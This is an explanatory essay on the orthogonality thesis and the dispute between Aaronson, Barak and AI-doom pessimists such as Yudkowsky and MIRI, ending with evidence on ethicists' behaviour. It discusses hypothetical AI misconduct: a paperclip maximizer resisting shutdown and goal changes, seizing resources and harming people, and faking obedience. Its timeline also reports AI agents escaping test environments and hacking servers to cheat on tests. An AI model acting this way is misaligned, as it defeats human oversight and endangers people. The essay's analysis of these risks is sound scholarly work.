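# Doubts about the orthogonality thesis among theoretical computer scientists, and the pessimists' replies

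## The orthogonality thesis and the people who dispute it

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent with almost any level of intelligence can have almost any ultimate goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard wording in 2012, and it is now common in arguments about whether artificial intelligence could destroy humanity. If it is true, a superintelligence (a machine that far surpasses people at every kind of thinking) might care about nothing that people care about. The pessimists, who think that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone if companies built it with present methods, tend to find the thesis almost obvious. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson disputed it in a March 2023 blog post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, at least for the kinds of machine that people are likely to build. Boaz Barak, another theoretical computer scientist,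 partly shares his doubt.

### Bostrom's statement

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) contains the widely quoted statement of the thesis: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Orthogonal means "at right angles". On a graph with intelligence along one axis and goals along the other, nearly every point represents a mind that could exist, and making a mind more intelligent does not move it towards better or worse goals. The graph is a simplification, since neither intelligence nor goals really vary along a single dimension.

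Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and he deliberately leaves out wisdom and moral insight. Someone could object that a brilliant planner with monstrous aims is not fully rational. Bostrom can accept this, because he is interested in what a powerful system would do, and such a planner would still carry out its aims.

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. If a woman saves money to buy a house where she can raise children, saving the money and buying the house are instrumental goals, and raising children is probably closer to a final one. The orthogonality thesis concerns only final goals, since intelligence does change instrumental ones. A more intelligent agent finds better means to its ends and abandons bad ones.

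Bostrom begins his case for the orthogonality thesis by warning that our intuitions about minds come from knowing human ones. Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, yet their brains were nearly identical in structure, and all human minds form one small cluster among the minds that could exist. An alien might well care about food, injury or offspring because it would have evolved, but an artificial mind need not care about any of them. Bostrom then argues that a search for good plans works the same way whatever the plans are for, so the search machinery does not limit the goal. He also draws some support from David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher, who held that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, learning more facts could not by itself give an agent a new final goal. Bostrom thinks the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong,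 as long as an agent's existing desires were strong enough to override any motivation its new beliefs produced.

He allows that a very stupid system could not hold a very complicated goal, because it would lack the memory, and that a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He adds a larger qualification in a footnote, which is that the thesis is about what is logically possible and does not imply that anyone could easily give a superintelligence whatever goal they chose. Much of the later dispute is about the difference between the minds that are possible and the minds that people will probably make.

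### The paperclip maximizer and instrumental convergence

Bostrom's examples of a superintelligence with an alien goal are a machine that counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, one that calculates digits of pi forever, and one that makes as many paperclips as it can throughout the universe it could ever reach. The paperclip example caught on. A paperclip maximizer might understand human values and ethics very well, but its only final goal is to make paperclips, so it is not malfunctioning when it pursues that goal at their expense.

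The paperclip maximizer stands for an AI with any goal that leaves people out, and hardly anyone expects a literal one. Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist, commented under Aaronson's post that the AI to fear might equally maximize some weird and complicated set of things, none of which is goodness.

It takes a second thesis from the same paper, instrumental convergence, to explain why such a machine would hurt anyone: agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means, because a few things are useful for almost any purpose. The paperclip maximizer will make more paperclips if it is still running next year, so it has a reason to resist shutdown even if it places no value on its own existence. It will also make more if it keeps the same goal, so it has a reason to stop anybody from editing that goal. Better reasoning and technology would raise its output. More matter and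 energy would too, since it could always turn more of either into paperclips. It therefore has reasons to harm people, who are made of matter it could use and who might try to switch it off.

A modest goal is less of a safeguard than it looks. Suppose a machine's only aim is to make 32 paperclips. Bostrom points out that it can never be quite certain it has made 32 good ones. If it maximizes its expected success, it will therefore count them again, inspect them again, and perhaps build better instruments for the inspection. Each check adds less than the one before, but even a minute gain is a reason to keep collecting resources as long as nothing else the machine could do is worth more to it.

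Bostrom treats convergence as a strong tendency with exceptions. An agent that faces rivals of similar strength, or that lacks the technology to expand using few resources, may not find it worthwhile to take everything. An agent may also have reasons to change its final goals. For example, it might come to value keeping promises for its own sake, and let others verify the change, because nobody would make deals with it otherwise.

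The orthogonality thesis is easily confused with instrumental convergence. In 2025 a reader of Aaronson's blog post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, about the book of the same name by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, objected that orthogonality must be wrong because curing disease and making paperclips would both require heavy industry and materials research. Aaronson answered that this sounded like instrumental convergence and did not count against orthogonality. The two machines might build the same laboratories for different purposes.

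### From the thesis to extinction

People who don't fear superintelligence often suppose that something so clever would also be kind. Bostrom concludes from the orthogonality thesis that nobody is entitled to assume this, though nothing about any particular machine follows from the thesis alone. He allows that deliberate effort might produce a superintelligence that values human welfare, but he thinks one devoted to calculating the digits of pi is just as possible and probably easier to build.

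The pessimists need several more premises to conclude that superintelligence would cause human extinction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, lays them out in *The Problem*, which it put on its website in February 2025. MIRI first claims that machines will not stop at the human level. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, went from knowing nothing about the game to outclassing every human player in three days. MIRI then argues that a superintelligence will pursue goals, because long tasks in a world full of surprises require both skill at getting around obstacles and a tendency to keep going.

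The next premise is that the goals will be wrong. Developers adjust a neural network until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing goals into it, and MIRI expects this process to produce unpredictable substitutes for the goals they intended. Its analogy is evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants and produced people who like junk food. Instrumental convergence supplies the motive for harm, because the machine would have reason to acquire resources and eliminate rivals, and people could always build a second superintelligence with different goals. Finally, MIRI expects the machine to be powerful. It asks readers to picture, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than ordinary people, which comes to about two hundred years of scientific progress every week. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at more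 than 90 percent if governments do not respond aggressively and soon.

The pessimists' case relies on the orthogonality thesis to support its premise about wrong goals. MIRI writes that docility and agreement about goals "don't come for free" with capability, since a system can give the right answers on an ethics test without having human values. If growing intelligence did pull an agent towards decent goals, developers could be as clumsy as MIRI thinks they are and still get a benign system, because it would correct their mistakes as it grew smarter. This is presumably why Aaronson called the thesis "one of the crucial underpinnings" of the case for doom.

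The reverse does not hold, and it seems to me the most commonly missed feature of the whole argument.

 

Someone can fully accept the orthogonality thesis and still expect humanity to survive, because they think developers will manage to instil tolerable goals or that no single system will ever have enough power to act on bad ones. People who doubt the thesis can also worry about AI. After reading a draft of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Aaronson was unsure about orthogonality in practice and sceptical of how quickly their imagined machine covers the earth in self-replicating nanotechnology, but he was convinced that governments must become more cautious about AI.

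### The participants

Aaronson is a professor at the University of Texas at Austin who works on quantum computing and on complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require (The Texas Orator, *An Interview with Dr. Scott Aaronson*, 2024). He wrote the March 2023 post while on leave at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, where he spent two years on safety research. A month later he told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP (2023) that he had never wholeheartedly endorsed or dismissed the worry about extinction. He also said he saw no reason to think the human brain marks the upper limit of intelligence, so he accepts the pessimists' first premise. He has since become more worried. In a later talk to students at MIT, *My Optimistic Vision for 2050*, he said that his friends who are terrified of where AI is leading are "probably correct to be terrified".

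In a comment on the 2023 post, Barak says he sees no reason to expect that a superintelligent AI will single-mindedly pursue one goal, and he doubts that a machine could fake obedience flawlessly until the time came to disobey. He disputes the pessimists' description of the machine, which is somewhat different from Aaronson's idea that knowledge improves values.

Yudkowsky has warned for decades that AI might kill everyone in pursuit of some strange goal. He and Soares co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Kraus (2025) reviewed for Lawfare in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Soares has also been Aaronson's main in-person opponent.

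Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Aaronson (2026) calls "the world's foremost blogger about AI", holds views much closer to Yudkowsky's than to Aaronson's. Early in 2023 he asked Aaronson why he put the chance of catastrophe at only 2 percent, and Aaronson wrote the March post partly in reply.

### The exchanges by date

- 6 March 2023: Aaronson publishes *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, which draws 180 responses. Yudkowsky objects that all of Aaronson's evidence comes from human beings. Aaronson replies that he never denied that a paperclip maximizer could exist, and that his claim concerns the minds people are likely to design.
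- Around 1 June 2025: Aaronson and Soares hold a conversation about the thesis at LessOnline, a conference for bloggers in Berkeley, which Aaronson describes in *Guess I'm A Rationalist Now* (2025).
- 10 February 2026: Soares speaks about the book and takes questions at the University of Texas at Austin, with Aaronson (2026) as host.
- 2026: The AI safety researcher known as davidad argues, in *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, that recent language models have grasped what it means to be good. His opponent replies that neither people nor machines have yet discovered any such thing.
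- 7 August 2026: Aaronson writes that AI agents have broken out of their test environments and hacked into servers, so far to cheat on the tests and not for strange goals of their own.
- 15 September 2026: Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, concedes that Yudkowsky was right about the greatest challenge facing civilization. He does not return there to the orthogonality thesis.

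## Which version of the thesis is in dispute

Aaronson rejects the orthogonality thesis and Yudkowsky defends it, but they mostly mean different claims by it. The weakest version, the existence form, is that highly intelligent minds with almost any goal are possible. Yudkowsky adds a strong form, which is that such a mind need not be more complicated or twisted than any other. Aaronson disputes a practical form, which is that greater intelligence does not tend to produce better goals in the minds people are likely to build.

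### Yudkowsky's two forms

In *Orthogonality Thesis*, a page on the explanatory website Arbital, Yudkowsky imagines that aliens offer us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We could earn the money without special difficulty by working out how many paperclips each plan produces, looking for plans that produce a lot, and keeping ourselves fed in the meantime. If we can do this thinking for pay, then a machine could do the same thinking because it wants paperclips. So at least one possible design is a paperclip maximizer, which is all the existence form of the thesis requires. Stuart Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence* narrows the claim slightly further. It is easy to make an agent less intelligent, so the thesis needs defending only for highly intelligent agents, and Armstrong exempts goals that are too complex for the agent to hold or that refer to its own intelligence.

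The strong form of the thesis is that an agent can want any goal for its own sake and face no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. According to Yudkowsky, if a superintelligence could make a galaxy of paperclips when paid to, a machine that wants paperclips for their own sake could do the job at least as well. Some goals are impossible whatever the agent's motive, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), Jessica Taylor, who used to work at MIRI, restates the strong form as the claim that the length of an agent's program is roughly the length of the program for its intelligence, plus the length of the goal's description, plus a constant. Taylor thinks this claim is wrong.

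Yudkowsky intends the strong form as an empirical claim. He says it would be false if a paperclip maximizer had to be somewhat unintelligent to avoid noticing how pointless paperclips are, while a machine working for pay had no such limit on its intelligence. It would also be false if a machine that rewrites itself found it especially hard to go on wanting paperclips. Both forms of the thesis concern the whole space of possible designs, so they allow for individual designs that can hold only some goals. For example, a theoretical agent called AIXI-tl can care only about its own sensory inputs. Neither form is a prediction about what researchers will choose to build.

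Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, the fuller copy of the page, preserves an argument between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, about how confident anyone should be in the strong form. Yudkowsky proposed as a test the claim that a paperclip maximizer could exist that was 95 percent as efficient a thinker as any other agent with the same resources, and about equal in technology. He was 99 percent confident of it. Christiano thought 99 percent was far too high, even if the bar dropped to 50 percent efficiency. He suggested that systems that simply want to spread might have a built-in advantage, because every other system must keep suppressing internal processes that multiply for their own sake, and that complicated goals might take more resources to pursue than simple ones. He thought that if orthogonality did fail, it was much more likely to fail for human values than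 for paperclips, so most of the plausible failures would be bad news, and doubting the strong form is not by itself a reason for optimism.

### What Aaronson concedes and what he denies

After Yudkowsky objected in March 2023, Aaronson went back to the Arbital page. He replied that if the existence form was the whole thesis, he was "fully on board with it". He disagreed only about the minds "we're likely to design or to be able to design", which he expected to be more "GPT-like", jointly learning about the world and what to do in it. He left Yudkowsky to decide whether this meant rejecting the strong form or whether the claim he rejected needed a new name.

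The version in dispute probably needs a new name. The strong form of the thesis is about how simple a paperclip maximizer could be to build for somebody who knew exactly how. Aaronson could accept the strong form too and still think that the methods people actually have will tend to produce something else.

Aaronson half-jokingly calls his view the Pretty Large Angle Thesis, by which he means that intelligence and good values are far from pointing the same way but are not at right angles either. He gives the example of people with IQs of 180 who have mastered philosophy, literature and science and now care mostly about heroin. Such people show that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals, but Aaronson calls separating the two "a nontrivial achievement" and says there was normally "some effort spent prying them apart". He likewise thinks a machine could master moral philosophy in order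 to deceive people without ever applying it to its own directive to make paperclips, but he denies that this would be trivial.

The remark about effort is the weakest part of this. If Aaronson means that a designer would have to add special machinery to keep the goal and the intelligence apart, he contradicts the strong form of the thesis and needs to explain what the machinery does. If he means only that the usual ways of producing intelligent minds don't produce this combination, the remark is more plausible, but then the exception can occur without any effort. Heroin, for example, can make clever people abandon their former values without anyone intending it, and a pessimist would expect careless training to do something similar.

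Notes at the end of Arbital's page come closer to the practical question. According to one, the methods people could feasibly use are varied enough to produce both AIs that share our values and AIs that don't. The opposing view in the notes is "pragmatic inevitability", the idea that almost every feasible method leads to an agent pursuing one particular goal. Aaronson asserts only a tendency, so he can accept that feasible methods could produce both kinds of AI. His disagreement with the pessimists is therefore about odds, and a proof about what can exist would not settle it.

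### What an angle would be worth

A worked example, which neither Aaronson nor his critics proposed, illustrates how much could depend on the angle. If a mind's ability and the goodness of its values are measured in standard deviations from a population's average, and the two together follow a normal distribution, then their correlation is the cosine of an angle θ, and a right angle means no correlation. For a mind 6 standard deviations above average in ability, the expected goodness of its values is 6 cos θ standard deviations above the population's average, with a standard deviation of sin θ. The chance that its values are worse than average is Φ(−6 cos θ / sin θ), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

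| Angle θ | Correlation | Chance of worse-than-average values |
|---|---|---|
| 105° | −0.26 | about 95% |
| 90° | 0 | 50% |
| 85° | 0.09 | about 30% |
| 75° | 0.26 | about 5% |
| 60° | 0.50 | about 0.03% |

At 75 degrees the correlation is weak. Ability accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in values, and clever people with bad values would be common in the ordinary population. Yet for the extreme mind the chance of bad values falls from 50 percent to 5 percent. This is the best argument for the Pretty Large Angle Thesis, since a correlation that hardly matters among ordinary minds could matter enormously for a superintelligence. The top row shows the same effect in reverse. The angle might be greater than 90 degrees if Christiano is right that failures of orthogonality tend to be unpleasant.

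The numbers depend on assumptions that nobody can check. Only about one person in a billion is 6 standard deviations above average, so no survey of people could show whether the trend continues that far. "Better than average" is also a low standard for something that might end up running the world.

A more serious problem is that a correlation measured in one population may not hold in another. Taller schoolchildren know more words, because older children are both taller and better read, but among adults the link mostly disappears. Even if human history shows a correlation between knowledge and decent values, we can't infer from that alone that machines would show it too. Joshua Zelinsky argued in the comments under Aaronson's post that more knowledge probably does bring human values closer to ones we call good, but that this is a fact about "a very specific brain type".

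Aaronson would need to know what causes the correlation before applying it to machines. If education improves people by widening a sympathy they already have, a machine with no sympathy would not improve in the same way. But if the improvement comes from reasoning itself, it should appear in anything that reasons well.

### The charge that the thesis is trivial

Critics have long complained that defenders of orthogonality prove the existence form and then use something much stronger. Geraschenko (2016) made an early version of this complaint in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, a comment on the Arbital page, which describes a thesis that is "true-but-useless" when its supporters defend it and "useful-but-implausible" when they use it. Geraschenko's test case was an agent with circular preferences, which prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the vast size of the space of possible minds supports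 orthogonality, it also implies that there should be brilliant agents like that. Defenders had answered that circular preferences don't count as goals. Geraschenko asked why intelligence wouldn't rule out other goals too if it rules out circular preferences. And if "any goal" just means any goal a powerful agent can have, the thesis is a tautology.

Yudkowsky replied that the size of mind space was only his opening argument, meant to loosen people's intuitions, and that his later arguments did not support circular preferences. He said that excluding such preferences changed nothing he cared about, because a friendly machine and a paperclip maximizer would both still be possible. Arbital's page similarly concedes that, to a sceptic, the argument from numbers supports at best an "ultraweak" form of the thesis, since the same reasoning implies that there should be minds that believe 2 + 2 =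 5.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the practice as a motte and bailey, in which people retreat from an ambitious claim to a more easily defended one when challenged. The modest claim here is that unfriendly AI is possible, and the ambitious ones are that it is fairly likely or that intelligence and goals have almost no relationship. The post partly blames the word "orthogonal", which many people read as "uncorrelated". In one small poll, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to mean that there was no relationship, or only an extremely weak one. In a reworded poll, 10 of 13 chose mere possibility, though a comment may have influenced them. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that people who use the term don't agree on what it means.

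The AI researcher Nora Belrose pursued the complaint in *Deconstructing Bostrom's Classic Argument for AI Doom* (2024), a recorded discussion with the social psychologist and philosopher Lance Bush. Belrose calls the thesis "trivial, false or meaningless/confused", depending on the reading. Belrose considers it trivial as a claim about which minds are possible and false as a claim about how often intelligence and particular goals go together. Belrose also accuses Bostrom of sliding from possibility to probability in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

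The accusation is a little unfair to Bostrom, who had a separate reason for expecting strange goals, namely that simple goals are easier to build in. That may well be wrong about machines that learn from human writing, but it is a premise about probability, and he stated it openly. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that it even implies a relationship between intelligence and goals, though not a comforting one.

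In *Contra Nora Belrose on Orthogonality Thesis Being Trivial*, the pseudonymous writer tailcalled argues that the thesis was not trivial for the young Yudkowsky. He had argued that people should build a superintelligence quickly, because it would work out the meaning of life and then achieve it, and the thesis helped correct this serious mistake. The commenters mostly granted this but objected that the thesis is compatible with any probability of bad goals from 0 to 1. One pointed out that it could even encourage someone to rush ahead, since if a machine can have any goal, you "just" need to give it a good one.

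SE Gyges makes a recent version of this complaint in *Counting Arguments and AI*, which compares Yudkowsky and Soares's book to the creationist argument that a working protein could never arise because nearly all possible proteins are useless. Evolution modifies proteins that already work rather than drawing them at random, which is why the human proteins for seeing red and green are about 96 percent alike. Similarly, developers start from human data and existing systems, so the enormous number of possible hostile minds is little evidence of which minds they will build. Gyges believes that this counting error is the core of MIRI's position and that supporters of orthogonality retreat to its modest version when challenged.

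Gyges is right that the size of a space gives no probabilities until someone specifies how likely each member is. The triviality charge succeeds against anyone who infers likely doom directly from the existence form, but not against MIRI's argument that training produces unintended goals, because that argument doesn't depend on drawing anything at random.

### Pressure towards something other than goodness

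Some critics of orthogonality expect intelligence to push goals in a direction that Aaronson would not welcome either. An older post, *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point. The goal may last for a while, but the post argues that an AI that doesn't waste effort on useless paperclips will survive better and eventually displace one that does.

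The pseudonymous writer lumpenspace developed this idea in April 2026 in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, drawing heavily on the philosopher Nick Land. Lumpenspace accepts that weird minds are possible and that intelligence doesn't imply human morality, but disputes "empirical orthogonality", the idea that a silly goal would plausibly survive realistic training, self-modification and competition. A paperclip maximizer has to keep its notion of a paperclip intact while its understanding of physics changes beyond recognition, keep caring about paperclips after learning that the goal was an accident of training, and turn down changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. All this takes effort, while its rivals pursue intelligence and power directly. Lumpenspace therefore expects the winners to value greater intelligence for its own sake, and warns that such a winner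 might not care at all whether we survive.

Critics in the comments objected that this doesn't address Yudkowsky's strong form, despite the title. The strong form concerns what a competent designer could build, and everyone already agrees that competition favours some goals over others. They added that the pessimists themselves insist that it is difficult to keep a goal stable through self-modification. Lumpenspace reasonably asked why, if a good goal is so hard to keep stable, we should assume that a bad one will remain so. But the pessimists need only that the goal, however it changes, doesn't settle on human welfare. Another commenter doubted that selection favours intelligence at all, given how well ants do, and imagined swarms of simple, fast-copying programs outcompeting a few brilliant ones.

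Lumpenspace sees the real crux as a different objection, that a machine with a silly goal, such as making paperclips, might have to win only once, after which it could suppress every rival. Lumpenspace replies that holding on to this victory would take endless intelligence, because the winner would have to repair itself, police its descendants and anticipate threats it could not fully model. That explains why the winner would stay intelligent, but not why it would give up its goal. A rough model that Christiano sketched on Arbital also counts against the idea that selection would quickly eliminate machines with silly goals. If two projects race to take over the world and their productivity varies a lot by luck, a 5 percent handicap lowers the handicapped project's chance of winning from 50 percent to about 48. Handicaps become decisive over many rounds, and there may not be many.

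Taylor takes a position between Land's and Yudkowsky's. The relationship between intelligence and final goals would be "diagonal" if goals converged on a single point as intelligence grew, and orthogonal if they were basically independent of intelligence. Taylor rejects both views in favor of the Obliqueness Thesis, arguing that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without bringing all agents to the same ones, and that minds don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve and values that stay fixed.

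One of Taylor's arguments is mathematical. In the standard theory, an agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is found by multiplying the probability of each possible world by the utility of the outcome there and adding up the results. Suppose we double the probability the agent gives to every rainy world relative to the dry ones, and halve the utility of everything that happens in the rain. This scales every product by the same constant, so the agent acts as it did before. We therefore can't tell from its behaviour how much is due to its beliefs and how much to its values. Since beliefs clearly change with intelligence, Taylor doubts that values are exempt. A critic could answer that some part of the agent might still stay fixed, and Taylor ranks this argument among the weaker ones.

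Taylor's better argument is about concepts. People define what they want in terms of the things they believe exist, and a more intelligent agent revises its beliefs about what exists. "Paperclip" is a natural category for a mind about as intelligent as ours, but it may be an awkward one for a mind that thinks in terms of some deeper physics. Taylor knows of no satisfactory way to translate an old goal into new concepts, and promises to drop the argument if somebody finds one.

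Taylor guesses very roughly that the angle between intelligence and values is 3 degrees, but admits that it is unclear what the number means. A commenter guesses 60. Neither figure belongs in the table above, because the angle measures how closely minds converge as they become more intelligent, and what they converge on need not be good. Taylor says that obliqueness doesn't make superintelligences moral, and doubts that anyone could build one that keeps people's current values. Another commenter objects that aligning AI is as important as ever so long as superintelligences can end up with different values. Taylor disagrees, arguing that people have less influence over the outcome than the alignment project assumes, and that whatever they did pass on would have to be translated, which would change it.

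## Whether knowledge improves values: the argument from education and history

Aaronson's main argument against the practical form of the orthogonality thesis is about education. He believes that learning makes people better as well as more capable, and he thinks that nobody who accepts the practical form can consistently believe this. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If the practical form is true, education and knowledge are not a means of moral betterment.
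2. Education and knowledge are a means of moral betterment.
3. Therefore the practical form is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. Aaronson supports premise 1 by pointing out that if learning leaves goals alone, it only makes an agent better at getting what it already wants. You would then want people who share your values to learn and everyone else to stay ignorant. He supports premise 2 from history, writing that education has widened people's empathy and crediting it with the abolition of slavery, the emancipation of women and individual rights. His claim is about what learning does on the whole, so he allows for exceptions. He thinks the world would have been better off if A. Q. Khan, the metallurgist who helped Pakistan build nuclear weapons, had never learned how.

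The commenter dankane asked why knowledge couldn't be good in itself and still do harm when bad actors have it. Aaronson agreed that it could, but said a believer in orthogonality couldn't call education useful without first asking what the students want. Dankane thought hardly anyone would dispute this, citing North Korea and nuclear weapons. None of this refutes Aaronson, since learning could improve most people's goals and still be dangerous in a few.

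Premise 1 has a bigger gap, because education involves people and the practical form is about machines. To close it, Aaronson has to add that learning will affect machines roughly as it affects people.

Education also does more than increase intelligence or knowledge. Schools set examples, reward some kinds of conduct and punish others, and usually try to make students decent people. If they succeed, that may only show that moral training works on children, which is compatible with Bostrom's thesis.

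The history behind premise 2 is hard to interpret because too much happened at once. As schooling spread, countries also grew richer, religious movements campaigned against slavery, and enslaved people revolted. Educated men owned slaves and wrote the defences of slavery. The record is consistent with Aaronson's claim that education improved people's goals, but we can't tell from it how much of the improvement was due to education.

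### The Second World War as a test

Aaronson calls World War II a "gargantuan, civilization-scale test" of the orthogonality thesis, and perhaps his best reason for optimism. He argues that the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted more intelligent and thoughtful people. The Allies had the physicists Leo Szilard, Niels Bohr and Enrico Fermi, the mathematicians Alan Turing and John von Neumann, and the philosophers Bertrand Russell and Karl Popper. Aaronson considers most Nazi professors second-raters who resented better colleagues, with a few exceptions such as the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan.

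Another commenter, Tom Bouely, replied with a list of brilliant people who served bad ends. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson made important contributions to biology and statistics, but they were also racists who helped found the eugenics movement. The German chemist Fritz Haber turned chlorine into a weapon in the First World War. In the Second World War, German rocket engineers used slave labourers from concentration camps to build missiles for terrorizing British civilians.

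Aaronson answered that the good side had better scientists, who built better weapons. This deals with the rocket engineers at most, since Haber worked on weapons in the First World War, and Galton and Pearson had nothing to do with either side's weapons. But Bouely's examples don't refute premise 2 either, because Aaronson claims only a tendency, which allows many exceptions. Aaronson's own list proves just as little, since anyone can collect famous names on either side. It also includes von Neumann, who, as a commenter recalled, argued for a preemptive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union that would have killed millions.

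The outcome of the war is no better as evidence. A commenter called Noah granted that scientists who fled Europe helped the American war effort, but pointed out that the Red Army did most of the fighting against Germany. It fought for Stalin, who purged intellectuals on an enormous scale and wanted his own totalitarian sphere in Eastern Europe. Another commenter, TGGP, thought the result needed no moral explanation, because a smaller group of countries had attacked the empires that controlled most of the world and had lost, as the smaller side usually does. Much the same had happened in the First World War, when there were no Nazis.

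Even if Aaronson is right that the Allies won because they had the better minds, he describes a side with better values gaining intelligent people, while his argument needs intelligence to improve people's values. Many of those people came because the Nazis persecuted Jews. As the commenter Quill observed, wanting freedom or safety doesn't make a refugee more moral than anyone else. The refugees' flight is good evidence that a persecuting state loses talent, but it is very weak evidence about a machine that does its own thinking and has no need to recruit physicists.

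A commenter called Lattice argued that if intelligent people do tend to be more moral, the correlation is alarming, because AI will give intellectual power to people who lack the decency that would normally have come with it. Lattice imagined "a billion racist Shakespeares" appearing well before any superintelligence. This objection doesn't challenge either premise, since it concerns people using AI as a tool, whereas Aaronson's argument concerns machines with goals of their own. But it does show that premise 2 could be true and offer little comfort.

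### Kindliness and judgment

In his reply to Bouely, Aaronson also distinguished kindliness from making morally justified decisions in new or unfamiliar situations, a distinction that matters more to his case than the war does. In his experience, kindliness has no correlation with education or intelligence. The second quality clearly correlates with both, he says, although a person can have it without being educated or intelligent, or lack it despite being both.

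Aaronson concedes a lot to the pessimists here. Kindliness is close to what they would call a good final goal, because a kind person wants other people to do well for their own sake. If it doesn't rise with intelligence, then the two are orthogonal, at least among the people Aaronson has met. The quality that does rise looks more like skill at working out what your values require when no familiar rule applies. Pessimists expect that skill to improve with intelligence, in a paperclip maximizer as much as in a person.

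Aaronson could answer that good judgment changes what people care about as well as helping them act on it. Many slave owners were presumably kind to their families and neighbours. They failed to recognize that the people they enslaved had the same claim to kindness, and an owner who came to see this would care about more people. This answer fits what Aaronson writes about widening empathy, and it is probably the best version of premise 2. But it depends on existing sympathy for others, which a machine might lack.

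### How philosophers and students behave

If moral learning improves people, professional ethicists ought to be a good group to study. Schwitzgebel and Rust, both philosophers, had led every published quantitative study of the question when they summarized their work in *The Behavior of Ethicists* (2014). They compared ethicists with other philosophers and, on some measures, with professors in other fields.

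Several of the studies measured behaviour directly. Schwitzgebel and Rust sent professors emails that appeared to come from undergraduates. Ethicists answered 62 percent, other philosophers 59 percent, and professors outside philosophy 58 percent. All three groups averaged 1.1 votes a year in the voting records of five American states. At conferences, people attending ethics sessions left behind about as many cups as people at other sessions. Among relatively obscure philosophy books that were off the shelf at leading academic libraries, 8.5 percent of the ethics books were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7 percent of the others.

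Schwitzgebel and Rust then combined 17 measures and counted how often each group broke the relevant norm. Ethicists broke it in 20.8 percent of 8,477 observations and other philosophers in 21.1 percent of 9,568. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.5 percentage points in the ethicists' favour to 0.8 points against them. They call the collection a hodge-podge, and some of the norms are debatable. Still, a difference this close to zero would be surprising if ethicists generally behaved much better.

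The ethicists did hold stricter opinions. In a survey of 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments, 60 percent of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, against 45 percent of the other philosophers and 19 percent of the professors in other departments. Yet 37 percent of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33 percent of the other philosophers and 45 percent of the other professors, differences small enough to be due to chance. The ethicists were somewhat more likely than the other groups to report eating no such meat in a typical week. Across all the issues surveyed, however, their conduct matched their opinions no more closely than other professors' conduct matched theirs.

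These results count against only part of premise 2. Everyone in the comparison was a professor, so the studies test what years of moral philosophy add to an already long education, not whether the long education did any good. Schwitzgebel and Rust also point out that they measured what was convenient, and that ethicists might behave better in ways they didn't measure, such as speaking more gently to their children. Other researchers surveyed professors in German-speaking countries and found much the same pattern, except that the ethicists there did eat less meat.

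Returning library books is very different from the decisions Aaronson had in mind. Someone could be careless about emails and still recognize when a whole society is going wrong, an ability close to the second quality in Aaronson's distinction. Schwitzgebel calls the idea that philosophers have this kind of insight the Grand Wisdom Hypothesis and tests it on the Nazi period in *Nazi Philosophers, World War I, and the Grand Wisdom Hypothesis* (2020).

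His data come from a complete list of German philosophy professors between 1932 and 1945. In 1932, 179 of them held the habilitation, a qualification beyond the doctorate that is roughly as demanding as tenure in the United States. Of these, 58, or 32 percent, joined the Nazi Party or one of its paramilitary organizations. Estimates for all German professors range from 21 to 25 percent. At least 30 of the philosophers belonged to the paramilitaries or were associates of the racial theorist Alfred Rosenberg, which suggests real enthusiasm or unusual opportunism.

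Philosophers could keep their jobs without joining. The Nazis classed 22 of the 179 as Jewish and barred them from membership. Among the other 157, about 37 percent joined and 30 percent suffered severe punishment, such as losing the right to teach, for political unreliability or for having Jewish relatives. The remaining third neither joined nor suffered severe punishment. Schwitzgebel concludes only that philosophers were not especially unlikely to become Nazis. He doesn't conclude that they were worse than other professors, because he has no equally detailed data on the others and the pressure on philosophers may have been greater. He also leaves open whether an unusual number of philosophers resisted.

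Aaronson might say that the 58 were the mediocrities. He writes that Martin Heidegger, the most famous of the Nazi philosophers, is exactly the sort of philosopher he would have expected to become a Nazi. The data can't rule this out, since they don't measure talent, but the claim is too easy to defend if he can decide who was second-rate after learning which side they took. The First World War is harder for him to explain this way, because philosophers whom nobody considers second-rate supported it. Schwitzgebel describes widespread enthusiasm for the war among European philosophers, with Russell a notable exception. Alfred North Whitehead, Russell's co-author, rebuked him for opposing it, and Ludwig Wittgenstein cheerfully went to fight for Austria.

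Experiments on students give more support to Premise 2. Schwitzgebel's 2013 review of the evidence on ethics teaching, *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, found no overall effect on conduct and too little research to draw much of a conclusion. Some years later, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer published a controlled study under the same title. They divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes into two groups. One group read an article against eating meat, and the other read one about giving to charity. Each group then discussed its topic for 50 minutes, and students could also watch a related video.

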